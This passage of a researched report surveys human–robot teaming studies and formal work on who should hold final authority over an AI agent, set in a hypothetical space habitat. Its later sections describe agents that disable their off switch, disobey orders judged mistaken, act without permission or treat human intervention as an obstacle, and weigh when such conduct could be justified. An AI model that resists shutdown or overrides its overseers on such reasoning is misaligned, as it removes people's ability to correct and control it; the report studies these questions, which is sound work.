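The robot's plans were better, but planning time accounts for 285 of the 347 seconds between the top and bottom rows. Participants planned on blank paper and made only one full plan each, so practice or a simple planning tool might remove much of the planning difference.

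Assembly took 62 seconds (11%) less with the robot's plans than with the participants' own, and 44 seconds (8%) less than with shared planning. Dividing each saving by its standard deviation across participants gives about 0.45 and 0.48, close to what statisticians call a medium effect. The published p-values of 0.02 and 0.01 fit one-sided tests; two-sided tests would give about 0.04 and 0.03. Practice made a similar difference, with teams finishing 66 seconds faster in their third session than in their first.

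Shared planning came between the other two. Similarly, Vaccaro and colleagues found that people and AI together usually did better than people alone, but not better than whichever of the two was better alone.

Participants' control over who did each job varied across the three arrangements, but Tercio always set the order of the jobs. The experiment therefore provides evidence about allocation but little about priority.

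### Why people preferred the robot's plans

Participants were most willing to work with the robot again when it assigned all the jobs, and least willing when they had to assign them all themselves. The researchers had expected people to like shared control best.

Participants also rated 21 statements after each session. In the 2014 analysis, only two of these ratings differed clearly between full robot control and shared control (the 2015 analysis of the same people lists seven). The two were satisfaction with the team's performance and the belief that the team had taken as little time as possible. Both are about results, which supports Gombolay and colleagues' conclusion that people would rather belong to an efficient team than have a say in its planning.

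But planning is also work, and one participant said that comparing times for three workers "was a headache for me". The ratings can't show whether people trusted the robot's decisions or were just glad not to do the planning themselves.

A minority disagreed. One person found it "soul-sucking" to take the thinking away from workers, and another wanted to choose more enjoyable tasks, even if the team finished slightly later. Some suggested that the robot should assign the tasks but let a person override it.

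When people had a say in the schedule, they also gave themselves 11 to 12% more work than the robot gave them. Gombolay and colleagues suspect the cause is the planning fallacy, in which people underestimate how long their own work will take and overestimate how long other people's will.

When participants could choose only their own jobs, they also tended to choose jobs that didn't depend on anyone else. They worked more independently than under the robot's plan in 58% of cases, compared with 38% when they planned for the whole team. The researchers noticed this only afterwards and treat it as a hypothesis. If it holds, an engineer who picks only her own tasks might spend the morning working alone while the robot waits for her to open the battery cabinet.

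### A person in the robot's place

The 2015 paper's second experiment, with another 24 participants, replaced the robot with a human co-leader. The co-leader worked at the robot's slow pace and pretended to plan with pen and paper, while an experimenter ran Tercio out of sight. The plans therefore still came from Tercio, but they seemed to come from a person instead of the robot.

Participants rated the human co-leader higher than the robot for trust, respect and appreciation, but the human's level of authority significantly changed only two ratings, again satisfaction with the team's performance and the belief that it had wasted no time. The robot's level of authority significantly changed nine of the 21 ratings, and all nine were better when the robot assigned every job than when the participant did. Gombolay and colleagues had predicted this difference because people expect a colleague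 to be able to plan but do not expect it of a robot. If surprise explains the effect, it may fade as people get used to robots that plan.

When people chose their own jobs, they also took on about 12% more work than under the co-leader's plan if the co-leader was a robot, and about 11% less if it was a person.

The researchers recommend giving robots as much autonomy as possible to coordinate a team. They base this on sessions in which the robot had complete information about the jobs and usually made better plans than the participant.

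### What people knew about their teammates

Gombolay, Bair and colleagues (2017), in *Computational design of mixed-initiative human–robot teaming that considers human factors*, tested whether people are less aware of their team's work when the robot plans it. Twenty students did the same Lego task, each under one of the three arrangements. Everyone had three minutes to study the finished schedule. After about 200 seconds of work, the experimenter stopped the team without warning and asked what each member was doing, had just done, had done so far and would do later.

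The score counts one error for every wrong task a participant names and one for every correct task she leaves out. If she says the robot is fetching a kit when it is idle, she makes one error. If she names the wrong kit, she makes two.

| Average number of errors | Participant planned | Shared planning | Robot planned |
|---|---|---|---|
| What everyone is doing now | 1.00 | 0.67 | 2.13 |
| What everyone has done so far | 3.38 | 6.67 | 7.88 |

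People knew least when the robot had planned everything, but awareness did not fall steadily as the robot's control increased. People who shared the planning made the fewest errors about current tasks, but the only statistically significant difference was between them and the people whose robot planned everything. For past tasks, the only significant difference was between people who planned everything and people who planned nothing. Each group had only about seven people, so the middle column is especially uncertain.

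The general direction fits earlier research on automation and awareness. Kaber and Endsley also found that people were more aware at intermediate levels of automation. People probably remember a plan better after writing it than after reading it for three minutes. Participants who had planned by hand were also more confident that they knew what the team was doing.

The experiment ended with the questionnaire, so nobody had to use this knowledge to take over from the robot. The questionnaire asked who would do the remaining tasks if the robot became unavailable, which is the question a crew would most need to answer after a breakdown, but the published error scores leave it out.

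These results led Gombolay and colleagues to qualify their earlier advice. They now recommend that people hold the main authority if they will probably have to step in, or if their poor awareness could do serious harm. Otherwise the robot can hold it. In the habitat, that might mean the program assigns sample analyses while the engineer assigns life-support repairs.

### Preferred tasks and idle time

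Two more experiments in the 2017 paper, with 18 people each, tested how a robot should handle people's preferences. In one, the robot asked participants whether they would rather fetch or build, and 14 chose building. For each person, it then planned one session that followed the preference, one that went against it and one that ignored it. All three schedules took about the same total time.

People liked the robot most when it followed their preferences, less when it didn't know their preferences, and least when it went against them. But the schedules also gave participants different amounts of work: 448 seconds when the robot went against their preferences, 373 when it followed them and 345 when it didn't know them. The assistant was usually the faster builder, so an efficient plan left few building jobs for anyone else. Participants with more work also tended to rate the team more highly,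 though the correlations were weak, at about 0.3 for the four ratings where they were significant.

The other experiment therefore varied preference and workload separately. The robot gave each participant either only tasks she liked or only tasks she didn't, and kept her either busy or about half as busy. According to the paper's table, being busier significantly improved 12 ratings and having preferred tasks significantly improved 10, though the two numbers are swapped in the text. People who were busy with tasks they liked felt most strongly that the team had worked as fast as possible, although all four schedules took about the same time.

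Gombolay and colleagues conclude that people will usually give up preferred tasks to help the team work better, but their experiments don't show this directly. No participant had to choose between a task she liked and an earlier finish, because the researchers deliberately kept the finishing times equal. The ratings support only the more modest claim that giving someone her favourite tasks may backfire if it leaves her idle much of the time.

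Even that may not carry over to a habitat, because an idle participant in the laboratory could only wait, whereas an engineer with two free hours could sleep or write to her family. The 2014 experiment found no significant link between idle time and satisfaction. The researchers note that tired workers might prefer more idle time.

### How much a Lego model can show

The Lego task favoured the program because the researchers had timed each job and given Tercio all the rules, so the participant knew nothing useful that the program did not. A real engineer may have information the program lacks, such as that a pump has sounded odd since yesterday. Gombolay and colleagues cite a study of aircraft carrier flight decks in which experienced operators, using rules of thumb, quickly made a plan that beat optimisation algorithms. The robot's lead over students with a blank sheet of paper may therefore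 be a poor guide to how it would compare with an expert.

The stakes were also low. A bad plan meant the team finished a toy a few minutes late, and the participants were students and young professionals who were not at risk of losing their jobs to a robot. Each worked with the robot for a single 90-minute session. People who are happy to let a robot do the planning for that long might feel differently after 500 days of taking instructions from it.

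The result may also depend on how much effort control takes. Most people in Merlo and colleagues' study preferred to choose their own pieces, but they only had to pick one up or speak to the robot. Gombolay's participants spent about five minutes assigning 16 jobs to three workers. People may like having control but dislike the planning it requires.

The MIT experiments give fairly good evidence that beginners are slower and worse than a program at assigning jobs with known durations, and that they are glad to let the program do it. The experiments give only weak evidence that crews in general want machines to be in charge.

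### Crews that plan their own days

NASA's Human Exploration Research Analog (HERA) is a 650-square-foot habitat (about 60 square metres) at the Johnson Space Center. In Campaign 6 (September 2021 to March 2023), four four-person crews each spent 45 days there on a simulated journey to Phobos, a moon of Mars. The stakes were still artificial, but the crews worked to their schedules for weeks.

*Collaborative System Usability in Spaceflight Analog Environments through Remote Observations* (Shelat, Marquez and colleagues, 2024) describes crews who gained control of their timetable in stages. They could not change it for the first seven days, could move many of the activities for the next eight, and managed their own changes for the last 30. They used Playbook, NASA software that displays everyone's timetable and highlights any activity that breaks a rule.

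During the eight days of limited autonomy, each crew member planned one whole day for all four people. She first led a meeting of up to half an hour about what everyone wanted, such as exercise after lunch or free time in the afternoon. She then had about an hour to make the timetable alone.

The meetings shortened from an average of about 12 minutes for the first two to about 4 for the last two, and two crews skipped one. This was perhaps because the crews became more efficient or because their preferences had not changed. Marquez (2025), in *Crew Autonomy through Self-Scheduling*, reports that the crews did not necessarily develop ways to track preferences, and recommends team check-ins of 15 to 20 minutes every week or two.

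The planners were meant to work alone, but audio recordings showed that 15 of the 16 consulted their crewmates, mostly about the timetable and what people wanted. Shelat and colleagues conclude that planning a crew's day is a collaborative task. The earlier meeting evidently did not settle everything, perhaps because people can't say what they would give up until they see which activities clash. If a program took over the planning, these conversations might stop, and crew members would then lose one way of learning each other's plans.

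The planning sessions lasted 29 minutes on average. That is less than 2% of the crew's productive time if four people have seven productive hours each, as in the Mars timeline that Dorais and colleagues reproduce. This figure excludes the time of colleagues whom the planner interrupted. Planners who chatted more about unrelated things reported less workload, perhaps because an easy session leaves time to talk. This was the only significant result of four such tests, so it may be due to chance.

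Karasinski, Shelat and Marquez (2025), in *Validation of Self-Scheduling Countermeasures in NASA's HERA Campaign 6*, tested whether software aids would improve self-scheduling. The 8 planners who had the aids finished 20% faster and broke 33% fewer scheduling rules than the 8 who didn't, but neither difference was statistically significant.

The result for speed is so uncertain because the recorded sessions varied widely in length, with a standard deviation of 19 minutes. Chance alone would typically make the averages of two groups of eight differ by about 10 minutes, while a saving of 20% is only about 6 minutes. To have an 80% chance of detecting a saving that small, a study would need roughly 170 people in each group, or about 85 four-person missions in total. HERA is better suited to finding out how crews work than to measuring small improvements, which researchers can test more cheaply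 in an ordinary laboratory.

### Small changes to the timetable

On other days, crews could also move flexible activities on their own initiative. In preliminary results from Campaign 6, Marquez reports that they rescheduled about one in four. About half of the changes in start time were 30 minutes or less, a third were 10 or less and a sixth were 5 or less.

Marquez found three common kinds of change. Crew members moved a later activity up to the present, slightly adjusted the time of a future one, or postponed one that was due to start. Many of these changes kept the timetable in line with what people were actually doing. Even a five-minute correction is useful, because if the timetable wrongly shows the engineer at lunch, a scheduling program might plan a handover while she is working on the scrubber.

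Crews made most of their schedule changes early in the day, early in the week, and on Saturdays, when the next week's timetable appeared. How often people made changes varied by mission and crew role. Marquez found no significant correlation with age, personality or general liking for autonomy, so it may be hard to predict who will use this freedom.

Crews left about three in four flexible activities where they were, which is also consistent with their accepting most of mission control's plan. They may have liked the plan, or had no time to improve it. The share of activities they moved does not show how much they valued being able to move them, since a crew member who changes one activity a week may care a great deal about that change.

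The Campaign 6 results do not show how much time and help planners need. Marquez expects a crew with software aids to be able to plan a complex day in under an hour, but was waiting for data from Campaign 7 to check this. That campaign had a similar design with more planning days, and Marquez intends to combine the data from both. *Analog Astronaut Self-Scheduling in NASA's HERA Campaign 7* (2025) is about the effect of one aid, called "No-Go Zones".

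### What people say they want

In *Integrating Artificial Intelligence in Human-Rated Spacecraft Systems for Long Duration Spaceflight Missions*, Anderson (2026) surveyed spaceflight specialists, most of whom had been astronauts or taken part in simulated missions. None of the 25 who answered wanted AI to make decisions with full autonomy. They preferred it as an assistant under human supervision and considered it essential that humans could always override it. They would accept very little risk from AI in life support or navigation, but more in scientific experiments.

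Anderson had approached 123 people, and about four in five did not reply. None of the 25 who did reply supported full autonomy, but even if they had been a random sample, about one in ten of the whole group could still have favoured it. People with strong feelings about AI may also have been more likely to answer.

People on Earth have similar wishes, though these vary with the task. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) surveyed 289 American adults who had used AI. Each considered nine of 45 possible tasks for an AI agent, one from each of nine areas of life. They were more willing to hand over communication and travel tasks than tasks concerning their health or profession. In their own words, many described an agent that does much of the work while a person stays involved, supervises or makes the final decision.

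People wanted more automation if they trusted the agent, had already used AI for the task or expected to save money. They wanted less if they thought automation would make the activity less fulfilling. Concern about privacy was not associated with how much automation they wanted once the other factors were taken into account. People who wanted the AI to lead also wanted more automation, but this explains little because the two questions are nearly the same.

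Wheeler and colleagues also cite a study of 844 work tasks, in which workers most often wanted an equal partnership with AI. For nearly half the tasks, workers wanted more human control than experts considered technically necessary.

### Why wishes and ratings differ

The surveys and the Lego experiments involved different decisions, which partly explains why their results seem to conflict. Most people in the Lego experiments were happy for the robot to assign everything, but the task was only to divide 16 small jobs among three workers. Anderson's respondents were considering AI on a spacecraft, where a decision could affect the air they breathe. Someone could consistently let a program assign sample analyses and refuse to let it switch off the scrubber.

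Survey respondents also had little reason to give up control, because keeping it took them no effort, so surveys probably underrate the burden of control. The Lego participants had to do the planning, and they could compare the result with a session in which the robot had done it for them. But they never had to live with a serious mistake by the robot, which an astronaut is likely to imagine when asked about autonomous AI, so short experiments probably underrate the value of control.

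The participants also differed. Students have no professional standing to lose if a robot plans the assembly of a Lego model, whereas astronauts have trained for years to make decisions under pressure and may see full autonomy as a judgement on that training. An astronaut's answer may also reflect what she wants NASA to build, not only what she would find convenient on a given day.

In the laboratory, the researchers decided which arrangement each participant worked under, and participants then rated it or said whether they would work with the robot again. These responses were not choices in the strict sense, because nobody had to pick an arrangement and accept the consequences. The HERA crews came closer to a real choice, because they could move their flexible activities or leave them alone.

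These results would make sense if people mainly want someone else to draft the plan and want to be able to change it. Some of the Lego participants proposed this, and both surveys suggest the same preference. But the Lego experiments did not include an override, and the timetable the HERA crews adjusted came from mission control, not from an agent.

A better test would let the robot assign the jobs and the participant change them. The researchers could then give her information the robot lacks, such as that a part is missing from one of the kits, and see whether she changes the assignments. She would have a reason to overrule the robot, but after letting it do the planning, she might not know enough about her teammates' work to make a better plan.

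## Who should have the last word on what an agent does next?

If the engineer changes the robot's assignments and the scheduling program still rates its own plan higher, the robot can follow only one of the two plans. Final authority is the right to settle such a disagreement, with no appeal at that moment. Some people think it should always belong to a person. Others would give it to the agent when people are too slow or out of contact, or transfer it between people and agents under rules that everyone accepts beforehand.

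### The case for each answer

The crew breathe the air, and no sensor can measure how much a sample is worth to them. They may also know things the program doesn't, as with the odd-sounding pump. *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) adds an argument about accountability. It reviews "meaningful human control", an idea from debates about autonomous weapons, where the main principle is that people must have the final say over lethal choices and so bear the moral responsibility for them. If people give up control completely, it is no longer clear who answers for the outcome. A human veto can also protect the crew from undiscovered faults in the agent.

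The case for giving the agent the last word is strongest when nobody can answer in time. If a seal fails while the crew are asleep, requiring the commander's approval to close the hatch may leave it open. Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, describes the crash of a Boeing 757 near Cali, Colombia, in 1995. The pilots tried to climb as soon as an alarm warned them about the terrain, but they did not retract the speed brakes they had extended for the descent. Inagaki argues that automatic retraction at full thrust could have prevented the crash, and that it is hard to imagine a pilot wanting full thrust with the speed brakes extended. But automatic retraction would have helped carry out the pilots' latest decision, not overruled it. The crash is therefore better evidence for letting machines act without permission than for letting them overrule people.

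In *Trust in Situation-Adaptive Automation for Systems Safety*, Itoh, Inagaki and Moray (1999) discuss a compromise called situation-adaptive autonomy. The automation can change its own level of automation and, when time is critical, may have the authority to decide. In the habitat, the commander might have the last word unless the pressure is falling and she has not answered an alarm within a minute. The crew can debate such a rule calmly, months before they need it. Inagaki accepts that situation-adaptive autonomy may conflict with the principle that people must remain the final authority over automation. He thinks qualitative discussion can't settle the matter and calls for mathematical models, simulations and experiments.

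### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) presents a simple model of when an agent has reason to let a person stop it. A robot tries to maximise a person's utility but is unsure how good a certain action would be for her. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, she either allows the action or switches the robot off.

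Suppose the robot proposes to disconnect a battery bank. This has a 60% chance of helping, worth +10, and a 40% chance of doing harm, worth −10. The engineer knows which would happen.

- **Act:** 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) = 2
- **Stop:** 0
- **Defer to her:** 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

Deferring is worth 4 more than acting because she prevents the harmful cases. The general proof uses the same idea. If *U* is the utility of the action, a rational person allows the action only when *U* is not negative. Deferring therefore yields the larger of *U* and 0, which is never worse than acting or stopping. It is better than both on average if the robot thinks *U* could be positive or negative.

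The robot benefits from waiting only because her decision carries information about *U*. If lightning switched it off half the time, waiting would be worth 0.5 × 2 = 1, and the robot would do better to act.

People make mistakes, and waiting takes time. Let *e* be the probability that she makes the wrong choice, and *d* the cost of the delay. She now allows a good action with probability 1 − *e* and a bad one with probability *e*, so deferring yields

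0.6 × 10 × (1 − *e*) − 0.4 × 10 × *e* − *d* = 6 − 10*e* − *d*.

This is better than acting only while 10*e* + *d* is below 4.

| Whom the robot could ask | Chance of error | Cost of delay | Value of deferring | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The engineer, awake | 10% | 0.5 | 4.5 | Defer |
| The engineer, woken at night | 35% | 1 | 1.5 | Act |
| Mission control | 2% | 4 | 1.8 | Act |

Mission control gives the best answers here, but they arrive too late to be worth having.

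The limit of 4 depends on the robot's confidence, *q*, that the action is good. When *q* is at least one half, the robot should defer only while 10*e* + *d* is below 10 × (1 − *q*). If delay does no harm (*d* = 0), it should defer only to people whose error rate, *e*, is below 1 − *q*, its own estimated chance of being wrong. At 60% confidence, it would defer to a person who errs less than 40% of the time. At 99%, it would ignore anyone who errs more than 1% of the time, which is a serious problem if its confidence is misplaced.

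An agent can be right to ignore a person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible to put an off switch within the toddler's reach. They assume that adults make fewer mistakes as the stakes rise. The probability that a person allows an action worth *U* is 1 ÷ (1 + *e*^(−*U*/β)), where *e* is now the mathematical constant and a higher β means a more error-prone person. If β is 5, she chooses wrongly about 12% of the time when the action is worth 10 or −10, but about 45% when it is worth 1 or −1. An agent could therefore sensibly consult her about a battery bank but decide for itself where to put a screwdriver.

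A robot made as unsure as possible about its objective couldn't tell which action to propose, so designers can't solve the problem that way. In simulations, the loss was greater when the robot had more actions to choose from. The model also assumes that the person is the robot's only source of information about its objective. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a robot with another source might disable its off switch, consult that source and then decide for itself.

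### Obeying people who make mistakes

The off-switch game covers a single decision. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that receives many orders and gradually learns from them what the person wants. The robot can carry out each order or do something else.

They proved that always obeying is the best policy if and only if the person is rational, meaning that she always gives the best order. Otherwise, a robot with a correct model of her can do better by sometimes disobeying. Suppose the scientist has told the robot every day for a month to keep the sample freezer running. If she then orders it to switch off the freezer when she means the heater next to it, her earlier orders are good evidence that she made a mistake. The more mistakes she makes, the more the robot can eventually gain by disobeying, but it also learns more slowly because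 her orders are less reliable.

The result depends heavily on the model being right. Suppose the robot's model of the physician includes time and battery use but not noise. She orders it to take a longer route, which uses more power, because the shorter one passes the sleeping quarters. No weighting of time and battery use makes the longer route better, so the robot treats her order as a mistake, takes the shorter route and wakes the people sleeping there.

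In simulations, Milli and colleagues found that robots whose models left out features the person cared about disobeyed too often, and sometimes did worse than robots that always obeyed. Robots whose models included extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than they needed to, but still did better than those that always obeyed. It is therefore safer to include too many features in a robot's model than too few.

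They also tested a precaution in which the robot obeys the first ten orders and checks whether those orders fit its model. If they often don't, the robot keeps obeying. They conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but that for now designers should make them err towards obedience.

These simulated people had stable preferences and made random errors. A real engineer with a mistaken belief about a battery may give the same bad order every time, and a robot that learns from her orders could take the mistake for a preference.

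An agent can also object to an order instead of simply obeying or disobeying it. Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* that a machine that always does what people ask may be unsafe, but that machines can also be wrong, so people should sometimes overrule a refusal. The robot could ask the scientist whether she meant the heater, and switch off the freezer if she repeats the order. She would keep the last word, and the robot would still catch most slips.

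### Faults in the agent's own goal

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, objects that an off switch is for emergencies in which other safeguards have failed, and the agent's model of what people want may be one of those safeguards. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the general framework behind the off-switch game.)

In Carey's example, an agent chooses between a safe option worth 1 and a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. Only the person knows which value the risky option has. One agent in ten has a programming error that reverses a sign, so it calculates +54 instead of −50. This agent believes the risky option is worth either 2 or 54. Both are better than 1, so no order to choose the safe option can change its choice, and it has no reason to obey a later order to shut down. The −50 outcome therefore occurs in 5% of cases, which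 lowers the expected value by 2.5. Because no outcome is worth more than 2, the person can expect to lose whatever she does.

If the programmers instead hard-code the agent to stop on command, the person can order the safe option and shut down any agent that disobeys. This yields 1 in nine cases out of ten and 0 in the other, an average of 0.9.

Hard-coding obedience to a shutdown command doesn't help if the agent can avoid situations where the command works. Giving it a large reward for shutting down doesn't help either, because an agent that is working properly would then shut down too. Carey recommends more generally that obedience depend on as little as possible, such as one small module that engineers have verified. In the habitat, that favours a physical switch that the robot can't reach or bypass.

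Later work has clarified what the original result requires. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that, when people are not fully rational, an agent will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain. But uncertainty is not enough. Carey's faulty agent was uncertain too, but it considered only the wrong possibilities. *Human Control* (2023) gives a set of conditions under which an agent that learns people's values will shut down whenever a vigilant person would ask it to. One is that people never request an unnecessary shutdown, and another is that the agent knows everything they have observed. The second condition fails in the case of the engineer who has heard an odd noise from the pump, because the agent does not know about the noise.

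*The Veto Variable* (2026) considers an agent that regards its goal as settled and sees human intervention as an obstacle with no value as a correction. The argument for deference does not apply to such an agent.

### When each side knows something the other doesn't

In the off-switch game, the person knows everything relevant. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption and finds that the agent's best policy can be to act without permission, even when the person is perfectly rational and both want the same thing.

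In their example, a person wants an AI assistant to delete some files. She knows whether her computer has the old or the new operating system, and the assistant knows which one the deletion code was written for. All four combinations are equally likely.

| Her system | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Old | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| New | −1 (nothing is deleted) | +5 |

If the assistant always asks without revealing which code it has, she should refuse on the old system, where running the code is worth −1 on average, and agree on the new one, where it is worth +2. The expected value is (−1 + 5) ÷ 4 = 1. The assistant does better if it runs old code without asking, since that loses at most 1, and asks only about new code. This raises the expected value to (3 − 1 + 5) ÷ 4 = 1.75.

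If the assistant could tell her which code it had, she would allow only the two good combinations, for a value of (3 + 5) ÷ 4 = 2. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that one side can have sole authority without any loss if it knows everything the other side knows, or if the other side can tell it everything. The effects of partial information or limited communication are less predictable. In some cases, the best policy involves less deference when the person has more information or the two sides can communicate a little.

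Asking only for approval therefore wastes much of the value of having a person decide. The scheduling program should show the engineer what it has found before it asks for her approval. If there isn't time for that, the crew may still prefer a rule that the program always asks. In the file example, that rule loses 0.75 on average, which could be acceptable in exchange for protection against a fault like Carey's.

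### Formal and real authority

In 1997, the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguished formal authority from real authority. *From Automation to Augmentation* (Espinal Maya, 2026) summarises formal authority as the right to decide and real authority as effective control over decisions. When one party is much better informed, it can have real authority while another has formal authority. If a commander approves every timetable because only the program has compared the alternatives, the commander has formal authority, but the program has most of the real authority.

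*The Oversight Game* (2025) models a case in which a person's formal authority depends on the agent's cooperation. The agent chooses whether to act or ask, and the person chooses whether to trust the agent or oversee it. She can intervene only if the agent asks and she has chosen to oversee.

In *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020) adapted Aghion and Tirole's model to ask whether an organisation should give the last word to an employee or an AI system. Their argument for the employee is that authority gives her a reason to pay attention, and that without it she may "fall asleep at the wheel".

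Suppose the mission director must decide who chooses tomorrow's repairs. The model works as follows:

1. The program finds out how good each option is with probability *E*, at no extra cost.
2. The engineer can find out too, but this takes effort, and she chooses how hard to try.
3. Whoever has authority picks their own favourite if they know which it is, and otherwise accepts the other's recommendation.
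4. If neither knows, they do nothing, which is worth 0.

The program's favourite option is the best one for the mission, worth 100. The engineer's favourite is worth 90. She gets half as much satisfaction from the program's choice as from her own. With a simple cost of effort that Athey and colleagues use, she finds out with probability 1 − 0.5*E* if she decides and 1 − *E* if the program decides.

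| Program finds out | Engineer finds out, if she decides | Value to mission | Engineer finds out, if program decides | Value to mission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 90 | 100% | 90 |
| 20% | 90% | **83** | 80% | 78 |
| 60% | 70% | **81** | 40% | 74 |
| 80% | 60% | **86** | 20% | 84 |
| 95% | 53% | 92 | 5% | **95** |

The engineer should make the final decision until the program is very good. Even when she has authority, the mission does worse with a program that succeeds 60% of the time than with no program, because she relies on it and investigates less. Athey and colleagues conclude that an organisation may prefer an AI system that is less reliable than it could be, or even an "antagonistic" one whose suggestions employees dislike enough to look for a better option.

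(One formula in their working paper implies that, with this cost of effort, the program should always decide. It has the ratio of the two efforts upside down. The figures above come from the paper's own payoff equations.)

The argument for human authority here depends on the engineer and the director wanting different things. If the engineer valued the mission's best option as much as her own favourite, she would try equally hard whether or not she had authority. That may be nearly true for the scrubber, since she breathes the same air as everyone else, but less so for the order of scientific work. Also, in the basic model a program that fails makes no suggestion, whereas a real one may confidently make a bad one.

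Evidence to test such models is scarce. Espinal Maya reviewed 120 papers on people and AI at work and found that only 14 dealt directly with who has the authority to decide.

### Automation bias

Giving people final authority does little good if they approve whatever the program suggests. Automation bias is the tendency to favour automated suggestions and overlook contrary information, even when it is correct. It can lead people to follow bad advice, or to miss a problem because no alarm has sounded. In one experiment, every pilot who received a false automated alert to shut down an engine did so, although they said in interviews that they would only have reduced it to idle.

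The off-switch example can show how much this matters. Suppose the engineer properly checks a fraction *c* of the robot's proposals, always correctly, and approves the rest unread. Deferring is worth 6 when she checks and 2 when she doesn't, before the cost of delay, so on average it yields

6*c* + 2 × (1 − *c*) − *d* = 2 + 4*c* − *d*.

Acting yields 2, so her veto adds 4*c* − *d*. If a delay reduces the yield by 1 and she checks one proposal in four, the veto adds nothing. If she checks fewer, the crew would be better off without the veto, although a person would be on record as having approved every action.

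A better program can make this worse, because people tend to check less as they come to trust it. Adding a second person doesn't necessarily help, because pairs of pilots have shown the same bias as pilots working alone. In one study, people showed less bias when they were accountable for the accuracy of their decisions. It probably also helps to send the engineer fewer proposals. If she has time to check ten a day, reviewing the ten that could do the most harm will protect the crew better than approving a hundred.

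Automation bias is a reason not to ask people to approve everything, but a much weaker reason not to give them the last word on a few serious decisions. It may make the engineer slower to notice that the robot needs to be stopped, but it doesn't otherwise affect a decision to stop it that she makes on her own initiative.

### Responsibility without the means to exercise it

In Aerospace America's *Professor Amy Pritchett Calls for Team Autonomy to Safeguard Global Airspace*, Pritchett describes an arrangement in which machines act on their own while people remain responsible for safety. The supervisor has to watch increasingly complex systems, notice subtle problems and take over immediately, often in situations she has rarely practised. Pritchett also criticises most autonomous systems for being unable to detect their own limits and signal that they need help. A supervisor in this position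 has formal authority, but her main role is to take the blame when something goes wrong.

Liu and Xu set a higher standard for meaningful control. People must understand how the system reaches its decisions and be able to intervene effectively, and it must be possible to trace responsibility to them. They also cite a definition that requires enough time to make an informed choice. By that standard, the mission director in the earlier example did not control the night's events, though the director did control the program's operating rules and can fairly answer for them.

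Waterson, Baber and colleagues (2025), in *Function Allocation for Responsible Artificial Intelligence*, propose that designers identify decision points, where a person or machine can choose what to do, separately from responsibility points, where they identify the consequences of their decisions. The program reaches a decision point when it closes a hatch at three in the morning. A responsibility point could come months earlier, when the director considers what might happen if the program can close hatches by itself.

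This also partly answers the objection that nobody is accountable when an agent has the last word. A program loses nothing when a sample spoils, and blaming it achieves nothing, but the person who gave it authority can be accountable for that choice if she knew what the program could do and could withdraw its authority. The objection still holds if the program can extend its own authority or if nobody remembers who granted it.

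### Authority that passes by rule

A rule agreed beforehand can account for both delay and error. Suppose the engineer errs 10% of the time and each minute of waiting adds a loss of 0.1. In the off-switch example, deferring is better than acting while 10 × 0.1 + 0.1 × minutes is below 4, so her answer must arrive within 30 minutes. The crew could give her the last word if she can reply within that time, and otherwise let the program decide. The same calculation would rule out mission control when a reply takes 40 minutes, but not when Mars is closer to Earth and a reply takes 10.

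The weak point is deciding when the exception applies. If the program judges whether time is critical, a fault that makes it overestimate the harm from waiting also gives it authority to act on that estimate. So the trigger should be something the program can't alter, such as a reading from a separate pressure gauge together with an unanswered alarm. The rule also needs to specify when authority returns to the commander, with a margin like the one for handovers.

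People may not accept the arrangement even if the calculations favour it. Itoh and colleagues consider situation-adaptive autonomy necessary for safety but are unsure whether people will accept it, so they studied how much people trusted such automation. A commander who distrusts the program might disable it, leaving the crew without its protection while she sleeps. During drills, she could see what the program does, and the crew could find cases where the rule works badly.

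### Single actions, goals and limits

The arguments so far mostly concern single actions. Liu and Xu distinguish final authority over crucial choices from the power to define an AI system's goals, which they think must belong to people. For individual decisions, they recommend dividing authority by risk. AI can decide routine, low-risk matters alone and make proposals under human supervision when the risk is moderate. People make the final decision when the risk is high.

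Final authority has to depend on urgency as well as risk. A pressure leak is one of the most dangerous things that can happen in a habitat, so a rule based on risk alone would reserve the decision for a person, even if everyone were asleep.

| Decision | Who could have the last word |
|---|---|
| Which sample the robot fetches next | The program |
| Whether to switch off the scrubber for maintenance | The commander |
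| Whether to close a hatch during a leak | The commander, or the program if she doesn't answer in time |
| How much battery risk a sample is worth | The crew |
| When the program may act without approval | The commander and the mission director |

The last two rows cover goals and limits, where the case for human authority is much stronger. The main argument for letting an agent decide is speed, but speed matters little here because a crew can take a week to settle how much a sample is worth. The main argument against letting the agent decide is that its goal may be wrong, and an agent that sets its own goals would have no outside check on that error.

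People can also use limits to influence decisions they won't have time to make. For example, closing a hatch might trap someone on the wrong side. Before any leak, the crew could decide that the program may never close a hatch while someone is in the leaking module, or that it may do so only after a certain time. People should make this terrible choice themselves.

A limit has to work differently from an ordinary preference. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) considers agents that maximise a single reward and can take an action that permanently replaces it with a higher one. It proves that no single reward can make such agents meet all of a standard set of requirements for accepting human correction across the situations it covers. It proposes separate rewards in strict order, with the safety rewards above the task reward. The earlier objection to strict tiers was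 that a tiny gain on the top goal outweighs everything below it. This is less of a problem when the top goal is yes-or-no, such as whether the robot has left its off switch alone, because many plans will satisfy it equally and the agent can choose the one that does the task best.

People can still lose control over an agent's goals through its individual actions. Suppose the program postpones the sample analysis every day for a month, each time for a good reason. Science has then, in effect, stopped being a priority without anyone deciding that it should. A weekly comparison of what the program put first with what the crew wanted would reveal this, and it would take the crew much less time than approving each day's changes.

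## How do existing rules and systems assign final authority?

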